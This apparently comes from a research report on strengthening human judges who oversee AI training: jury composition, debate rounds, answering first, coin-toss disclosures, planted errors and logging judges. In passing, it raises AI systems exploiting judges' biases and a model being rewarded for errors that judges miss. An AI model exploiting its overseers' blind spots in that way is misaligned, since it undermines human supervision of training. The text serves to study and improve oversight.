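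In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that researchers have barely examined the human judgments on which AI training depends. They list five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased judgment and limited attention. A jury is a reasonable remedy for lapses of attention, since different people usually miss different things, but it does much less to correct a bias that all its members share.

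AISI asks whether giving more weight to confident judges would help. It probably wouldn't if the judges share a belief, because the belief could make them confident as well as wrong. In the fallacy experiment by Nahar and colleagues, readers missed more flaws under a human label but were no less confident in their judgments.

Choosing jurors with different attitudes to machines looks more promising. In the example above, five believers would always be wrong on the questions where the belief misleads them. If only two of the five held the belief, and the others were each right 87.5 percent of the time, the majority would be right on 67 percent of those questions. With one believer, the figure would be 92 percent. To select such a jury, developers would need a good measure of belief in neutrality and enough people who didn't hold it.

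A unanimous verdict can be a warning that something has influenced all the judges. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, under which a defendant went free if the judges voted unanimously to convict. He shows that this rule is the best defence against someone who can capture the whole court, because a captured court will produce a consensus. Five independent judges who were each right 70 percent of the time would all agree in only 17 percent of cases. If a panel agreed in 60 percent, developers should look for a common influence, although some questions might just have been easy. Rejecting every unanimous verdict would discard many correct ones, so it would make more sense to have people who hadn't seen the AI's argument review them.

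Developers can also compensate for weak judges by adding rounds of debate. Kenton and colleagues weakened their AI judge and let the AI that had written the answer reply to its critic. The weakened judge was then nearly as accurate as the normal judge was without the reply. Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to give most of the verdicts in future training, while people design the rules and audit the results. A belief in machine neutrality would then matter mainly in the audits, because people who think the AI judge is impartial may not reread the debates.

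### Measures with some experimental support

A judge who writes down an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, this kind of forced reflection made people reject more of the AI's suggestions, both wrong and correct. Answering first also adds time to every case, so it is probably best suited to decisions where accepting a wrong answer would be much worse than rejecting a right one.

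Answering first can also lead people to count the same evidence twice. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023) points out that someone who has examined the data may treat an AI's prediction from the same data as independent information. Suppose a document makes a judge 75 percent confident, and an AI that has read the same document agrees. If the judge treats this agreement as a second source of equal strength, the odds rise from three to one to nine to one, and the judge becomes 90 percent confident. But if the AI noticed only what the judge had already noticed, the judge should stay at 75 percent. A judge who thinks the AI is a neutral outsider may be especially likely to make this mistake, so the instructions should list what the AI has read.

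A protocol can show judges the evidence before the AI's verdict. People who see a verdict first may look for reasons to justify it, and *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* suggests that examining the evidence first can reduce this. Jain and colleagues' raters benefited at first from seeing quotations without a verdict, but showing the verdict afterwards is a different design and could bring back some of the over-reliance. Someone also has to choose the evidence, and a search that doesn't depend on the AI being judged would add time and expense.

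Judges who don't know that a machine wrote an argument can't apply their beliefs about machines to it, but the fallacy experiment gives little reason to expect much from hiding the source. Readers were more lenient when they thought a person had written a comment, so judges could become *less* careful if they assume that unlabelled text is human. They also couldn't use what they know about AI systems, such as that they sometimes invent citations.

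### Proposals

**Telling judges that the AI didn't choose its side.** In a consultancy experiment where a coin toss decides what the AI argues for, the AI's support for an answer is not evidence that the answer is right. Telling judges this is the most direct way to correct a belief in neutrality, and it takes only a sentence. But in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, participants who were warned about an AI's side became harder to persuade of the truth. Judges who heard about the coin toss might likewise dismiss good evidence.

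Researchers could tell half the judges that a coin toss decided which answer the AI argues for, tell the rest only that an AI will argue for an answer, and then compare how many wrong and right arguments each group accepts. The coin-toss statement would apply to both AIs in a debate, so it shouldn't favour either. Developers shouldn't say this about an ordinary assistant that chooses its own answer, because it would be false.

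**Checklists.** Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and each side's replies before they decide. Across their detective stories, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, and others 46 percent, but this doesn't show that asking people to focus on evidence would make them more accurate. They also note that checklists and similar procedures have made courtroom judges' decisions more consistent. More consistent decisions aren't necessarily more accurate, since a checklist with no item about missing information could make judges consistently overlook omissions.

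People who see almost nothing but sound work will struggle to stay alert, and AISI is looking for ways to help auditors of AI with this problem. Developers could plant known errors among the real answers and measure how many the judges catch. This would partly answer Wei Dai's question about where the ground truth would come from.

Suppose judges review 1,000 answers, 50 of which are flawed. Adding 50 answers with planted errors would double the number of flawed answers and increase the judges' work by 5 percent. If judges caught half of the planted errors, developers could estimate the true catch rate for such errors to within about 14 percentage points.

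The estimate would apply only to errors like the planted ones, and an AI trained against human judges may make very different mistakes. Bahner and colleagues saw a similar problem in students who practised with one kind of failure and then missed another. Developers would also have to keep verdicts on planted errors out of the training data. Otherwise, the model would be rewarded for each planted error that a judge missed.

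A log could record which sources a judge opened, how long they spent on each, and whether they changed their mind before or after reading it. Developers could then review the verdicts that judges approved without opening any sources, and distinguish lucky guesses from careful decisions. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes a more detailed record in which judges rate each smaller claim and their confidence in it, while another AI flags claims likely to exploit a bias. This would show where an argument persuaded the judge, but judges who saw the flags might check only the flagged claims.

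Logging software is cheap, but reviewing the logs takes time, and some judges will object to being monitored. Judges whose pay depends on the log can open every source without reading any. Even an accurate log can mislead, because people can open the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion, as some of Bahner and colleagues' students did. Asking judges to copy out the line that settled each question would be slower, but it would show whether they had found the relevant evidence.
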